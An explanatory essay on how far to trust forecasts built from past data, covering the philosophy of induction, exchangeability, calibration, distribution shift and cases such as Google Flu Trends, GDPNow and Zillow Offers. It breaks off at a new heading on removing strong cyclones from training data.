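# Relying on AI forecasts when the future may not resemble the past

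## What a forecast from past data assumes

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely something is to happen. Weather services, banks and hospitals use models that forecast from records of the past, and anyone with a browser can now ask a language model for a forecast. All of these models apply patterns from their records to a time the records do not cover, which works only if the world stays the same in the relevant ways.

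Suppose a model forecasts 140 arrivals at a hospital's emergency department next Monday, and the manager must set the rota today. If another hospital across town closed on Friday, the model's records may contain nothing like next Monday, and staffing for 140 will probably leave patients waiting. But if nothing like that has happened, and the model has been more accurate than her hunches over the past year, staffing for 170 because last Monday was dreadful means rejecting the better estimate and paying nurses to stand idle. She can't tell from the figure 140 whether following the forecast or rejecting it is the bigger risk, so she needs to know what the model assumes.

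### How models use the past

The simplest kind of model is a fitted trend. An analyst picks a shape, such as a straight line or a curve that doubles at regular intervals, and a computer fits it to the past observations, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between them and the curve. The forecast is the height of the curve at a later date. Because the model reduces the past to two or three numbers, it is easy to see that it assumes the shape will continue and that future observations will fall about as far from the curve as past ones did.

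A machine-learning model gets its rules or parameters from training data, a set of past cases. Each case pairs a description with an outcome, such as the income and debts on a loan application and whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come close to the known outcomes. For a new applicant, the model then predicts roughly the outcome that was common among similar past applicants. The model may not include time at all, but its forecasts assume that the link between description and outcome still holds.

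The assumption is harder to identify when the forecast comes from a language model. Developers train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing that ends at a cutoff date, then usually train it further to answer questions. If someone asks how likely a government is to fall by March, the answer draws on patterns in what people wrote about earlier governments. Many systems can also search for reports published after the cutoff, but searching does not change the model's parameters, so how much a new poll or resignation affects the forecast still depends largely on older text. Nobody can list the patterns that went into a particular answer, so nobody can check whether each one still holds.

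### Hume, Russell and Goodman on induction

Induction is inference from what people have observed to what they have not, and philosophers have argued about its basis for nearly three centuries. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume gives the example of expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish him because earlier bread did. The reasoning behind this expectation can't be a proof like those of geometry, because denying a proved conclusion is a contradiction, and nature could change its course without contradiction. He can imagine, for example, something that falls from the clouds like snow but tastes of salt. Nor can the reasoning be an argument from experience, because every such argument already assumes that the future will conform to the past, and using one to support that assumption would be circular.

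The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* uses the name "Uniformity Principle" for the supposition that the future will resemble the past. It notes that commentators still disagree about how sceptical Hume meant to be. On some readings, he was describing how people infer the future from the past, by habit rather than reason, and was not judging whether the inference is justified.

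Either way, Hume's argument removes the guarantee behind a forecast from past data but gives the hospital manager no reason to prefer guessing. Her hunch of 170 comes from her own experience of Mondays, so it assumes, as the model does, that the future will resemble the past. A random guess doesn't need that assumption, but nothing else supports it either. Hume himself wrote that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He also made the more practical observation that the hidden nature of a thing can change, and sometimes does, while its visible qualities stay the same. A loan application today may look exactly like one from ten years ago and carry a different risk. That is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the process behind the training data and the process behind the cases that the model must now forecast.

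In Bertrand Russell's chapter *On Induction* (available from Standard Ebooks), a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If the chicken's confidence grows with every feeding, it is most confident on the morning it dies. Russell comments that more refined views about the uniformity of nature would have been useful to the chicken. Presumably it needed some idea of why the man was feeding it, which a list of feedings doesn't contain, however long it is. Russell also considers the argument that people have experience of the future because every past day was once a future day and turned out to resemble the days before it. He answers that this is experience of "past futures", while the question concerns future ones. The same answer applies to a forecaster who cites ten good years as evidence about the years ahead.

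The chicken may have reasoned well from the evidence it had. Russell insists that a probability is always relative to some data. A man who has seen a great many white swans may soundly argue that all swans are probably white, and finding a black one doesn't show that he misjudged the probability given his evidence. If he learns that colour varies a lot within many animal species, he has new evidence and should lower his confidence. Likewise, a model's forecast can turn out wrong without having been a bad forecast, and a person who knows a relevant fact that the model lacks may have good grounds to depart from the forecast.

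Nelson Goodman (1983) raised a different difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, where he wrote that "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we extend the first regularity, an emerald first examined after t will be green, but if we extend the second, it will be blue. The same rule of inference, applied to the same emeralds, gives contradictory forecasts.

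A natural objection to "grue" is that its definition contains a date. Goodman's answer, as Norton (2003) sets it out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, is to define "bleen" as blue before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would then have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" would contain the date. Norton replies that this perfect symmetry holds only in contrived settings, and that ordinarily further facts separate the two descriptions. For instance, traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and no known process ties those traces to the date on which somebody looks at the stone. On his account, the riddle is a problem only for methods that cannot use such facts, above all the bare rule "some As are B, so all As are B".

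Norton's reply seems enough in practice, though it should worry anyone whose model is close to the bare rule, such as a program that extends a column of numbers with no other input. Regularities also run out in everyday life and mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41 × 41. *Probabilism and Induction* argues that there is no reason to expect the future to resemble the past until somebody specifies in what respect, since nobody expects it to resemble the past in being past. The hospital manager has to ask in what respect next Monday should resemble earlier Mondays, and whether the right reference class (the set of past cases that supplies a base rate for the new one) is all Mondays or only winter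 ones.

### Exchangeability

Statisticians have an exact version of the assumption, called exchangeability. Past and future cases are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. For example, if someone draws balls from an urn and puts each one back, white then black is as probable as black then white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural formalisation of Hume's idea that the past resembles the future, because it treats early and late cases alike.

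The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what this commits a person to. For an endless exchangeable series of yes-or-no outcomes, the person's probabilities must be the same as if one fixed proportion θ governed every case, each case were an independent draw, and the only uncertainty concerned the value of θ. The probability of any particular sequence of n outcomes with k yeses is then

∫ θ^k · (1−θ)^(n−k) · p(θ) dθ, taken from θ = 0 to θ = 1,

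where p(θ) expresses how plausible each value of θ was before the data came in. The forecaster may not know θ, but θ doesn't move.

If every value of θ starts out equally plausible, the formula leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after k yeses in n cases, the probability of a yes next time is (k+1)/(n+2). Ninety white balls in a hundred draws give 91/102, or about 0.89, and a hundred white balls give 101/102, or about 0.99. For a chicken that has eaten on each of 100 mornings, the probability that it eats on the next is also about 0.99. The arithmetic is correct, but the exchangeability assumption fails because the man is feeding the bird up to a certain weight, so late mornings are not interchangeable with early ones.

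Exchangeability doesn't determine how much to learn from the data. After three yeses in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/5 for a fourth. If someone instead treats every possible sequence of outcomes as equally probable, the probability is 1/2, because two sequences of length four begin with three yeses, and only one of them ends in yes. It would still be 1/2 after a million yeses. Both starting assumptions are exchangeable and sound impartial, but only under Laplace's do past outcomes change the forecast.

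According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the No-Free-Lunch theorems in machine learning show that if all logically possible futures get equal weight, then on average no learning algorithm does better than random guessing. An algorithm therefore needs some prior assumption about its subject matter, which computer scientists call inductive bias. Under the same equal weighting, no human judge would beat guessing either, so the theorems are not a case against learning from data, though people sometimes read them that way. They rule out a method that is good in every possible world, but they allow guarantees that hold if a particular model's assumptions do.

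*Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry* (Epstein and Seo, 2010) argues that exchangeability is a larger assumption than it looks. As a statement about evidence, it means only that the person has no information that distinguishes one case from another. But combined with subjective expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, it also implies that the person is completely confident the cases are identical.

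Analysts often make a weaker assumption than full exchangeability. They may treat cases as exchangeable only within groups, so that weekdays can be swapped with other weekdays and weekends with other weekends. When the data follow a rising trend, the observations are not exchangeable, so analysts fit a curve to the trend and assume that the deviations from it are exchangeable. The forecast then depends on having the right curve.

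### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation is estimation within the range and combinations of conditions that the training data cover. Extrapolation is forecasting outside that range or those combinations. For example, if a lender's records include many students and many large mortgages but no student with a large mortgage, a forecast for such an applicant is an extrapolation, even though the data cover each of her characteristics separately.

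Suppose ten people in a town have caught an infection, and the total number of people infected after t weeks follows one of two curves. The exponential curve, 10·e^(0.5t), grows by the same percentage every week forever. The logistic curve, 1000/(1+99·e^(−0.5t)), starts out nearly the same but levels off towards 1,000.

| t | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 74 | 69 |
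| 6 | 201 | 169 |
| 8 | 546 | 355 |
| 10 | 1,484 | 600 |

An analyst with counts up to t = 4 sees a gap between the two curves of about 6 per cent at most, which a few missed cases would hide. The choice of curve hardly matters if she wants the total at t = 2.5, where one gives 35 and the other 34. At t = 10, one total is almost two and a half times the other.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the logistic formula by e^(0.5t) shows where the difference comes from. The formula becomes 1000·e^(0.5t)/(99+e^(0.5t)), so the ceiling noticeably affects the count only when e^(0.5t) is sizeable next to 99. That term is 7.4 at t = 4 and 148 at t = 10. The early counts therefore carry very little information about the ceiling, and a better fitting procedure can't make up for that.

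A belief about limits can settle which curve to use. If the town has 1,000 residents and nobody can catch the infection twice, the exponential forecast for t = 10 is impossible, but the analyst knows that from the census, not from the infection counts. The size of the limit also matters. With the same start and a ceiling of 10,000, the logistic curve gives 73 at t = 4 and 1,293 at t = 10, much closer to the exponential than to the first logistic. Someone who assumes that growth must flatten eventually and plans for 600 may be as badly wrong as someone who extends the exponential without thinking. If the decision can wait until t = 6, the extra data would help a good deal.

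### Calibration and the Brier score

Many forecasts are probabilities, and no single outcome can show whether a probability was right. As with Russell's point about the swans, an event given a 70% chance may well not happen. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

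Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. For example, if it rains on five days out of ten, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7−1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

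The forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. A second forecaster gives 80% on five of the days, four of which turn out wet, and 20% on the other five, one of which does. He is equally well calibrated and scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. A third forecaster sorts the days the same way but gives 100% and 0% instead. She is completely wrong on two days and scores 0.20, so her overconfidence cancels part of the improvement from sorting the days.

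These measures summarise forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Using them as a guide to next month is itself an induction, because it assumes that next month's cases will resemble the ones already scored.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means giving a forecast more weight than its accuracy under present conditions justifies, and under-reliance means giving it less. The same degree of trust can therefore be about right one year and over-reliance the next if the forecast becomes less accurate. An override is a person's decision to replace or change a model's forecast, and it may correct over-reliance or be a case of under-reliance.

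Psychologists have named two tendencies that lead people astray. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary information. For example, the manager has read about the closure across town but still staffs for 140 because the screen shows 140. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person.

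Algorithm aversion is a tendency, so a person can show it without making an error in the particular case. The manager shows it if she rejects the 140 only because it came from software and would have accepted the same figure from a colleague. This is true even in the week of the closure, when she happens to be right to reject it.

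## What has changed since the data were collected

The hospital manager knows about the closure across town because the local paper reported it. But the news is a poor guide to whether a forecast is still accurate, because it misses many changes that make forecasts worse and covers many that don't. She has to ask whether the change is in the kinds of patients who arrive, how common the outcome is, or the link between the kind of patient and the outcome.

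### Inputs, base rates and relations

Suppose the hospital has a second model, which estimates from a patient's age and symptoms whether that patient will need a bed. Call the inputs X and the outcome Y. The training data come from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, it splits in two equivalent ways, where the bar means "given":

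P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

A shift in the mix of inputs changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). If a retirement home opens near a hospital, more patients will be over 80, but an 80-year-old with chest pain will be as likely as before to need a bed. The forecasts for individual patients stay good as long as the training data included enough old people.

A shift in the base rate changes how common an outcome is, P(Y), but not how the features are distributed given that outcome, P(X|Y). In a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but its symptoms stay the same.

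A shift in the relation changes P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. If the hospital opens a clinic that treats chest pain within an afternoon, the same patients arrive but fewer of them need beds. Researchers usually refer to covariate shift, label shift and concept drift, though their usage varies.

A change in the base rate can make a forecast unreliable even when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose 1,000 people take an infection test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of infected people) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of uninfected people).

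| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |

Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for the change without retraining anything. An infected person is nine times as likely as an uninfected one to set off the alarm (0.9/0.1), so the odds that an alarm is right are nine times the base-rate odds. That gives odds of 9 × 1/4 = 9/4 (a 69% chance) at a base rate of 20%, and 9 × 1/49 = 9/49 (about 16%) at 2%. A doctor who still reads every alarm as a 69% chance of infection after the base rate has fallen to 2% is over-relying on the test. Ignoring the test would also be a mistake, since even at 2% an alarm makes infection nearly eight times as likely as it was before the test.

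A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to repair, and it can be almost invisible. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives a case where two inputs swap weights. Suppose a borrower's reliability used to depend on 2 × income + 1 × savings, each measured from the average, and now depends on 1 × income + 2 × savings. If income and savings are independent and vary in the same way, the distributions of the inputs, the outcomes and the model's forecasts all stay the same. But for an applicant with income one unit above average and savings one unit below, the model still forecasts +1 when the correct value is now −1.

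More old data would not help this lender. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) makes the same point about tables of data in general, where old cases may carry little information about the new relation between inputs and outcome. It proposes using a language model to add outside knowledge, such as what each column means and what is distinctive about the new place.

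### Structural breaks

When the cases form a series over time, a lasting and usually sudden change in the process behind them is called a structural break. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied why economic forecasts fail after breaks. Part of their answer is that even a model that described the past perfectly will repeatedly err in the same direction once the long-run mean has moved. Bad specification alone doesn't cause a sudden failure. If a model omits a relevant variable but nothing shifts, it will forecast about as badly as it fitted the past, so its past errors show what to expect.

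Suppose weekly sales have hovered around 100, and a model forecasts that next week's sales will be halfway between the latest figure and 100. The mean later moves to 130, and sales stay there. The table compares the model with the rule "same as last time".

| Week | Sales | Half-the-gap model | Same as last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 115 | 130 |
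| 3 | 130 | 115 | 130 |

Neither method predicts the break. After it, the cruder rule is right immediately, while the model forecasts 115 every week until somebody changes the 100 inside it. A forecaster can also leave the model unchanged and add its latest error to the next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. In week 3, this gives 115 + 15 = 130.

Real sales are noisy, and Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, notes that copying the last value doubles the error variance, because last week's noise is added to this week's in the forecast error. If the noise is independent from week to week and has variance σ², the mean squared error after the break is 2σ² for "same as last time" and 15² + 1.25σ² for the half-the-gap model, so the copying rule is better only if σ is below about 17. With noisier sales, the half-the-gap model has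 the smaller mean squared error, even though it was fitted to a mean that no longer holds. If week 1 was a one-off spike and sales return to 100, the model misses by 15 in week 2 and the copying rule by 30.

A forecaster who suspects a break has to compare its likely size with the ordinary noise. In this example, switching to the copying rule gives better forecasts if the mean has moved by more than about 1.7 standard deviations. One odd week isn't enough evidence of a shift that large, but several errors of similar size in the same direction are good evidence.

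### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) come out with a delay. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 to 2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Correlation ignores a constant error, so a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates were close to those figures. For example, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

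The engineers matched those 50 million queries against only 1,152 CDC data points, so some queries were bound to fit by accident or because they followed the season. They removed some of these by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball, a winter sport. In 2009 swine flu spread in the summer, and the model underestimated it. Google responded with a version that used about 160 variables. That version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, at times by more than 50%. After two more updates, Google closed the service in 2015.

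The summer of 2009 broke a seasonal pattern the model depended on. The later overestimates, like the 115s in the table above, were a long run of errors in one direction, and Google probably caused some of them. It reported in June 2011 that its search engine now suggested additional search terms, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as fever now returned possible diagnoses. These features could prompt people to search for flu treatments, which would change the relation between searches and illness. Frightening news stories may also have led healthy people to search, though that is a weak explanation for two years of overestimates. Outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed, because Google never published the search terms the model used.

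Katsikopoulos and colleagues then tested a rule with no parameters, which forecasts that this week's share of flu visits will equal the most recent week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. This comparison somewhat favors the rule because it uses the CDC's final figures, which include revisions made after the first release. For the weeks with first-release figures, the errors using those figures were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. They attribute the rule's success to its lack of memory. It isn't fitted to past winters, so it can't carry forward a pattern that no longer holds, and it doesn't use search data, so searches made out of curiosity don't affect it.

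Katsikopoulos and colleagues read the result as a point in favour of simple rules under uncertainty. Castle disagrees. She thinks the rule won because it adapts to a shifted mean, and builders can design a complex model to do the same. She points out that a fixed average is even simpler and usually useless, and that the rule always lags behind an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases rise from 100 to 150 and then to 225, the rule forecasts 150 for the last period. In *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues add a "trend-recency" rule, which assumes the latest trend will continue. If "trend" means the latest increase, this new rule forecasts 200 for the same period.

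I think Castle has the better of this argument, and an earlier analysis supports her.

In 2014, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that Google Flu Trends was less accurate than a regression on the CDC's earlier reports, according to Katsikopoulos and colleagues. The average error in the 2014 analysis was 0.49 points for Google's estimates, 0.31 for the regression and 0.23 for a model that combined the two. The searches still contained information about flu that the CDC's earlier reports lacked, so dropping them entirely would also have been a mistake.

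### Policies that change behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted under one policy may be useless for forecasting the effects of another. The patterns in the data depend on what people expect, and people revise their expectations when the policy changes.

Suppose firms hire more only when prices rise faster than they expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. For decades inflation averages 2% and everyone expects 2%, so in the occasional year when it reaches 4%, unemployment is a point lower. A model fitted to those decades captures this pattern correctly. If the central bank then aims for 4% every year to keep unemployment down, firms come to expect 4% and the gain disappears. The Lucas critique doesn't apply as long as the policy and expectations stay the same, so the model's forecasts may remain good under those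 conditions.

Expectations about policy distorted a well-known forecast in early 2025. GDPNow, a model at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, gives a running estimate of growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) for the current quarter. On February 28 its estimate for the first quarter fell from +2.3% the week before to −1.5%. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, traces much of the fall to gold. Owners were moving gold into the United States before any tariffs could apply to it, and monthly imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January. Most of this gold was moving from foreign vaults to American ones, but the model treated it as imported goods that Americans would consume, which lowered its estimate of GDP.

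The relation between total imports and GDP had therefore shifted, because the mix of imports had changed. The shift affected the model because it did not separate out gold. Pat Higgins, the economist who developed GDPNow, altered the code within a week, and from March 6 the bank published a second version that excluded gold.

The first official estimate of growth, on April 30, was −0.3%. The Atlanta Fed (2025) reported in May that the standard version had finished at −2.7% and the gold-adjusted one at −1.5%, so removing the gold halved the error from 2.4 points to 1.2. Much of the remaining error came from inventories. Both versions estimated that inventories would add 0.30 points to growth, while the official estimate was 2.25 points, partly because the statisticians had made their own adjustment for the rise in imports.

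Anyone who dismissed GDPNow in March and followed the banks instead would have gained little accuracy. Figures that Calculated Risk (2025) collected in the first week of March put GDPNow at −2.4%, Goldman Sachs at +1.3% and Bank of America at +1.9%. They missed that first official estimate by 2.1, 1.6 and 2.2 points respectively, so the distorted model did about as well as Bank of America and worse than Goldman Sachs. Knowing about the gold justified correcting the model for it, which is a much smaller step than ignoring the model.

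GDPNow has also become less accurate overall. The Atlanta Fed put the average error of its final estimates at 0.51 percentage points before the pandemic and 0.65 from 2021 to early 2025, using the gold-adjusted figures for the last quarter. But GDPNow was still slightly more accurate in the later period than the consensus of professional forecasters at comparable horizons. A model whose errors have grown may still be the best available if the world has become harder for everyone to forecast.

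### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can influence the outcome it aims to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a forecast of a crowded emergency department can keep people at home.

Suppose the hospital posts its forecast online, and people with minor complaints stay away when the number is high. If arrivals equal 180 minus half the forecast, posting 140 brings 110 patients. If an analyst then retrains the model by using each outcome as the next forecast, arrivals will be 125, 117.5, 121.25 and so on, approaching 120. A forecast of 120 brings exactly 120 patients, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable.

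Retraining doesn't always reach a stable forecast. If people respond three times as strongly, so that arrivals equal 300 minus 1.5 times the forecast, 120 is still a stable forecast. But starting from 140, retraining gives 90, then 165, then 52.5. Each new forecast is the best fit to the latest data, yet it misses by more than the one before. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when forecasts strongly influence outcomes, a single stable model may not exist.

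The general definition uses the expected loss of a model θ on the data that appear once θ is in use:

Risk(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a case Z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using θ. A stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data it brings about. A performatively optimal model has the lowest risk when each candidate is evaluated on the data that candidate brings about. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that the optimal model's risk is never higher than a stable one's. Low risk here means accurate forecasts, which may not help the depositors of the bank that failed as predicted.

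Performativity also makes it harder to judge whether a forecast was right. If the manager diverts ambulances because the model forecasts 140 arrivals, and 115 people come, the recorded error is 25. But the forecast may still have been right about what would have happened without the diversion. She could check by posting the forecast only on randomly chosen days and comparing arrivals on those days with arrivals on the others, which would separate the effect of the forecast from changes in the town.

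### Zillow's house-buying programme

Acting on a forecast can also change which cases the forecaster ends up with. This may have mattered at Zillow, an American property website. From 2018, its Zillow Offers programme bought homes directly from owners and resold them. On November 2, 2021, the company announced it would close the programme.

Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company also reported limits on its capacity to renovate and resell homes. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032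 (Michigan Public, 2021), so it held a growing stock whose value depended on later prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found it too hard to forecast prices six months or more ahead.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that Zillow had first blamed a labour shortage but had in fact struggled to read an overheated pandemic market. If so, Zillow's loss would be an example of a structural break, in which price growth changed between purchase and sale. This inference is plausible, but the company's statement does not break down the loss by cause or explain how much software and employees each contributed to the prices.

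Zillow could also have lost money in a steady market. Suppose ten houses are each worth $300,000, and a model values five of them $20,000 too high and five $20,000 too low. Its average error is zero. But if owners know what their houses are worth and accept only generous offers, the company buys the five overvalued houses and loses $20,000 on each. Testing the model on all ten houses would not reveal the problem, because the company's offers determine which ones it buys. It is not known whether this happened at Zillow. Waiting for a calmer market would help if changing prices caused the losses, but not if this selection did.

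### Monitoring for drift

Organisations that use a model regularly can compare new data with the training data every week or month, a practice called drift monitoring. Changes in the mix of inputs are the easiest to detect because the inputs are available before the outcomes. A hospital, for example, can see that its patients are older on average than before.

A change in the base rate can also show up early if the model's error rates have stayed the same. With the infection test described above, the share of people who set off the alarm is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the base rate. A clinic that sees this share fall from 26% to 11.6% can therefore calculate that the base rate has fallen from 20% to 2%.

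The calculation fails if the test itself has changed. Suppose the base rate falls to 2% while specificity drops to about 75%, perhaps because a harmless virus has begun to trigger the test. The alarm rate is still 26%, so the clinic's chart shows nothing unusual, but only about 7% of the alarms are correct.

Monitoring also depends on how the inputs are defined. The Atlanta Fed (2025) explained in April that the usual monthly series for gold imports had never exceeded $9 billion in its 35 years, and that it did not include the surge of early 2025. The trade statistics had classed the gold bars as "finished metal shapes", so an analyst who watched only the series labelled gold would have missed the surge. Swiss export figures, which often come out a week or more before the early US trade report, did show it.

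False alarms are also a problem. If a monitoring system checks 100 independent inputs every month and flags any that differ from the past at the 5% level, it will flag about five a month even when nothing has changed. A real change in the inputs may also be harmless, if the relation between inputs and outcomes still holds and the training data covered the new cases. A manager who suspends the model at every flag will spend much of the year relying on a worse forecasting method.

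Outcomes are the real test of whether the relation has changed, but they can take a long time to arrive. The hospital knows Monday's arrivals by Tuesday, whereas a lender may wait years to learn who repaid. Detecting a small change also requires many cases. If 10% of borrowers used to default, a 12% default rate among 900 new loans is only two standard errors above the old rate. And the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so its outcomes cover only some of the people the model makes forecasts about.

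Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that shows why the inputs can't settle the matter. For a yes-or-no forecast from a model h, it says

new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + d + λ

The old error is the share of past cases that h gets wrong, which can be calculated from past outcomes. The term d measures how much the inputs have changed. Any two models in the same family disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and d is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. It can be estimated without new outcomes. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old error and new error that any one model in the family could achieve, and calculating it requires the new outcomes.

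The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves this smallest total. On the new cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is at most d higher on the new cases than on the old ones. On the old cases, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding d to these error rates gives the bound.

If λ is small, a model that did well on the old cases will do well on the new ones as long as the inputs haven't moved much. If λ is large, a model that did well on the old cases will do badly on the new ones. Its old and new errors must add up to at least λ, so the new error is at least λ minus the old error. With an old error of 5% and a λ of 40%, the model will be wrong in at least 35% of new cases, even if d is zero and charts of the inputs show no change. The lender whose two inputs swapped weights has this problem.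 *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a related bound with separate terms for the change in the inputs and the change in the relation, and the term for the relation again depends on the new outcomes.

Old data can't be used to estimate λ, however many past cases there are. A small sample of recent outcomes can at least begin to provide an estimate, and so can knowledge of events since then, such as a new clinic or a shipment of gold. Within a month, the manager can check a few recent Mondays. A lender with three-year loans has to decide long before the outcomes arrive, so it must judge from what it knows about its borrowers whether the old relation still holds.

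## Whether AI models can forecast events beyond their data

A forecast can fail even when the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed, because the training data may cover only part of that relation. Suppose a model predicts hospital arrivals from temperature, the hottest day in its training data reached 35°C, and Monday is expected to reach 40°C. Even if heat affects people as it always has, the forecast depends on how the model extends the pattern past 35°C, and different kinds of model extend it differently.

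### How models continue a pattern

A decision tree sorts past cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day was hotter than 33°C. Its forecast for a new case is the average outcome of the past cases in the same group. Once a day is hotter than the highest temperature in these questions, additional heat doesn't change the forecast. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, so it can never forecast an outcome higher than the highest one in its training data.

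Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input and w and b are values learned in training. The result is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. A finite number of units can produce only so many bends, so the network's output follows a straight line once the input has passed the last one. Keyulu Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that the outputs of trained networks tend to become straight lines soon after the input leaves the range of the training data.

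Suppose the true number of arrivals at temperature T is 100 + 0.2·(T − 20)². A tree groups all days above 33°C together, and a network continues the slope that the curve has at 35°C.

| Temperature | True arrivals | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C | 139 | 139 | 139 |
| 40°C | 180 | 139 | 175 |
| 45°C | 225 | 139 | 205 |

The network does better here because the true curve is nearly straight for a few degrees past 35°C. But if arrivals level off at 145 because people stay indoors, the network's forecast for 40°C is 30 too high and the tree's is only 6 too low. The records cover only cooler days, so they can't show whether arrivals will keep rising or level off.

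Training can also pull forecasts towards the average. Developers often train a model to minimise squared error, and the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 44°C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 36°C. The mean is 37.6°C, with an expected squared error of 10.2, compared with 12.8 for forecasting 36°C and 51.2 for 44°C. If the local record is 40°C, a model that minimises squared error won't forecast a new record, even if it has learned the probabilities exactly.

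Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar effect on maps in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. A model that forecasts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't, so training favours smooth maps. Muted extremes are therefore weak evidence that a model can't extrapolate, since the same training would also mute extremes well within the model's data.

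Physics-based weather models start from equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that nothing in these equations changes when the weather passes a historical record. Using them to forecast a day hotter than any on record is still extrapolation, but evidence from far outside the local weather archive supports the assumption that air will obey the same laws that day.

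Physics-based models also contain simplified rules for processes too small for their grids, such as convection. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that rules suited to most weather may work less well in extremes. AI weather models still depend on physics-based ones. Beucler and colleagues explain that most AI models learn from reconstructions of past weather that physics-based models helped to produce, and most start each forecast from a similarly produced estimate of the current atmosphere.

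Weather forecasting has become the best-measured test of extrapolation, because researchers have long archives and every forecast gets an answer within days.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

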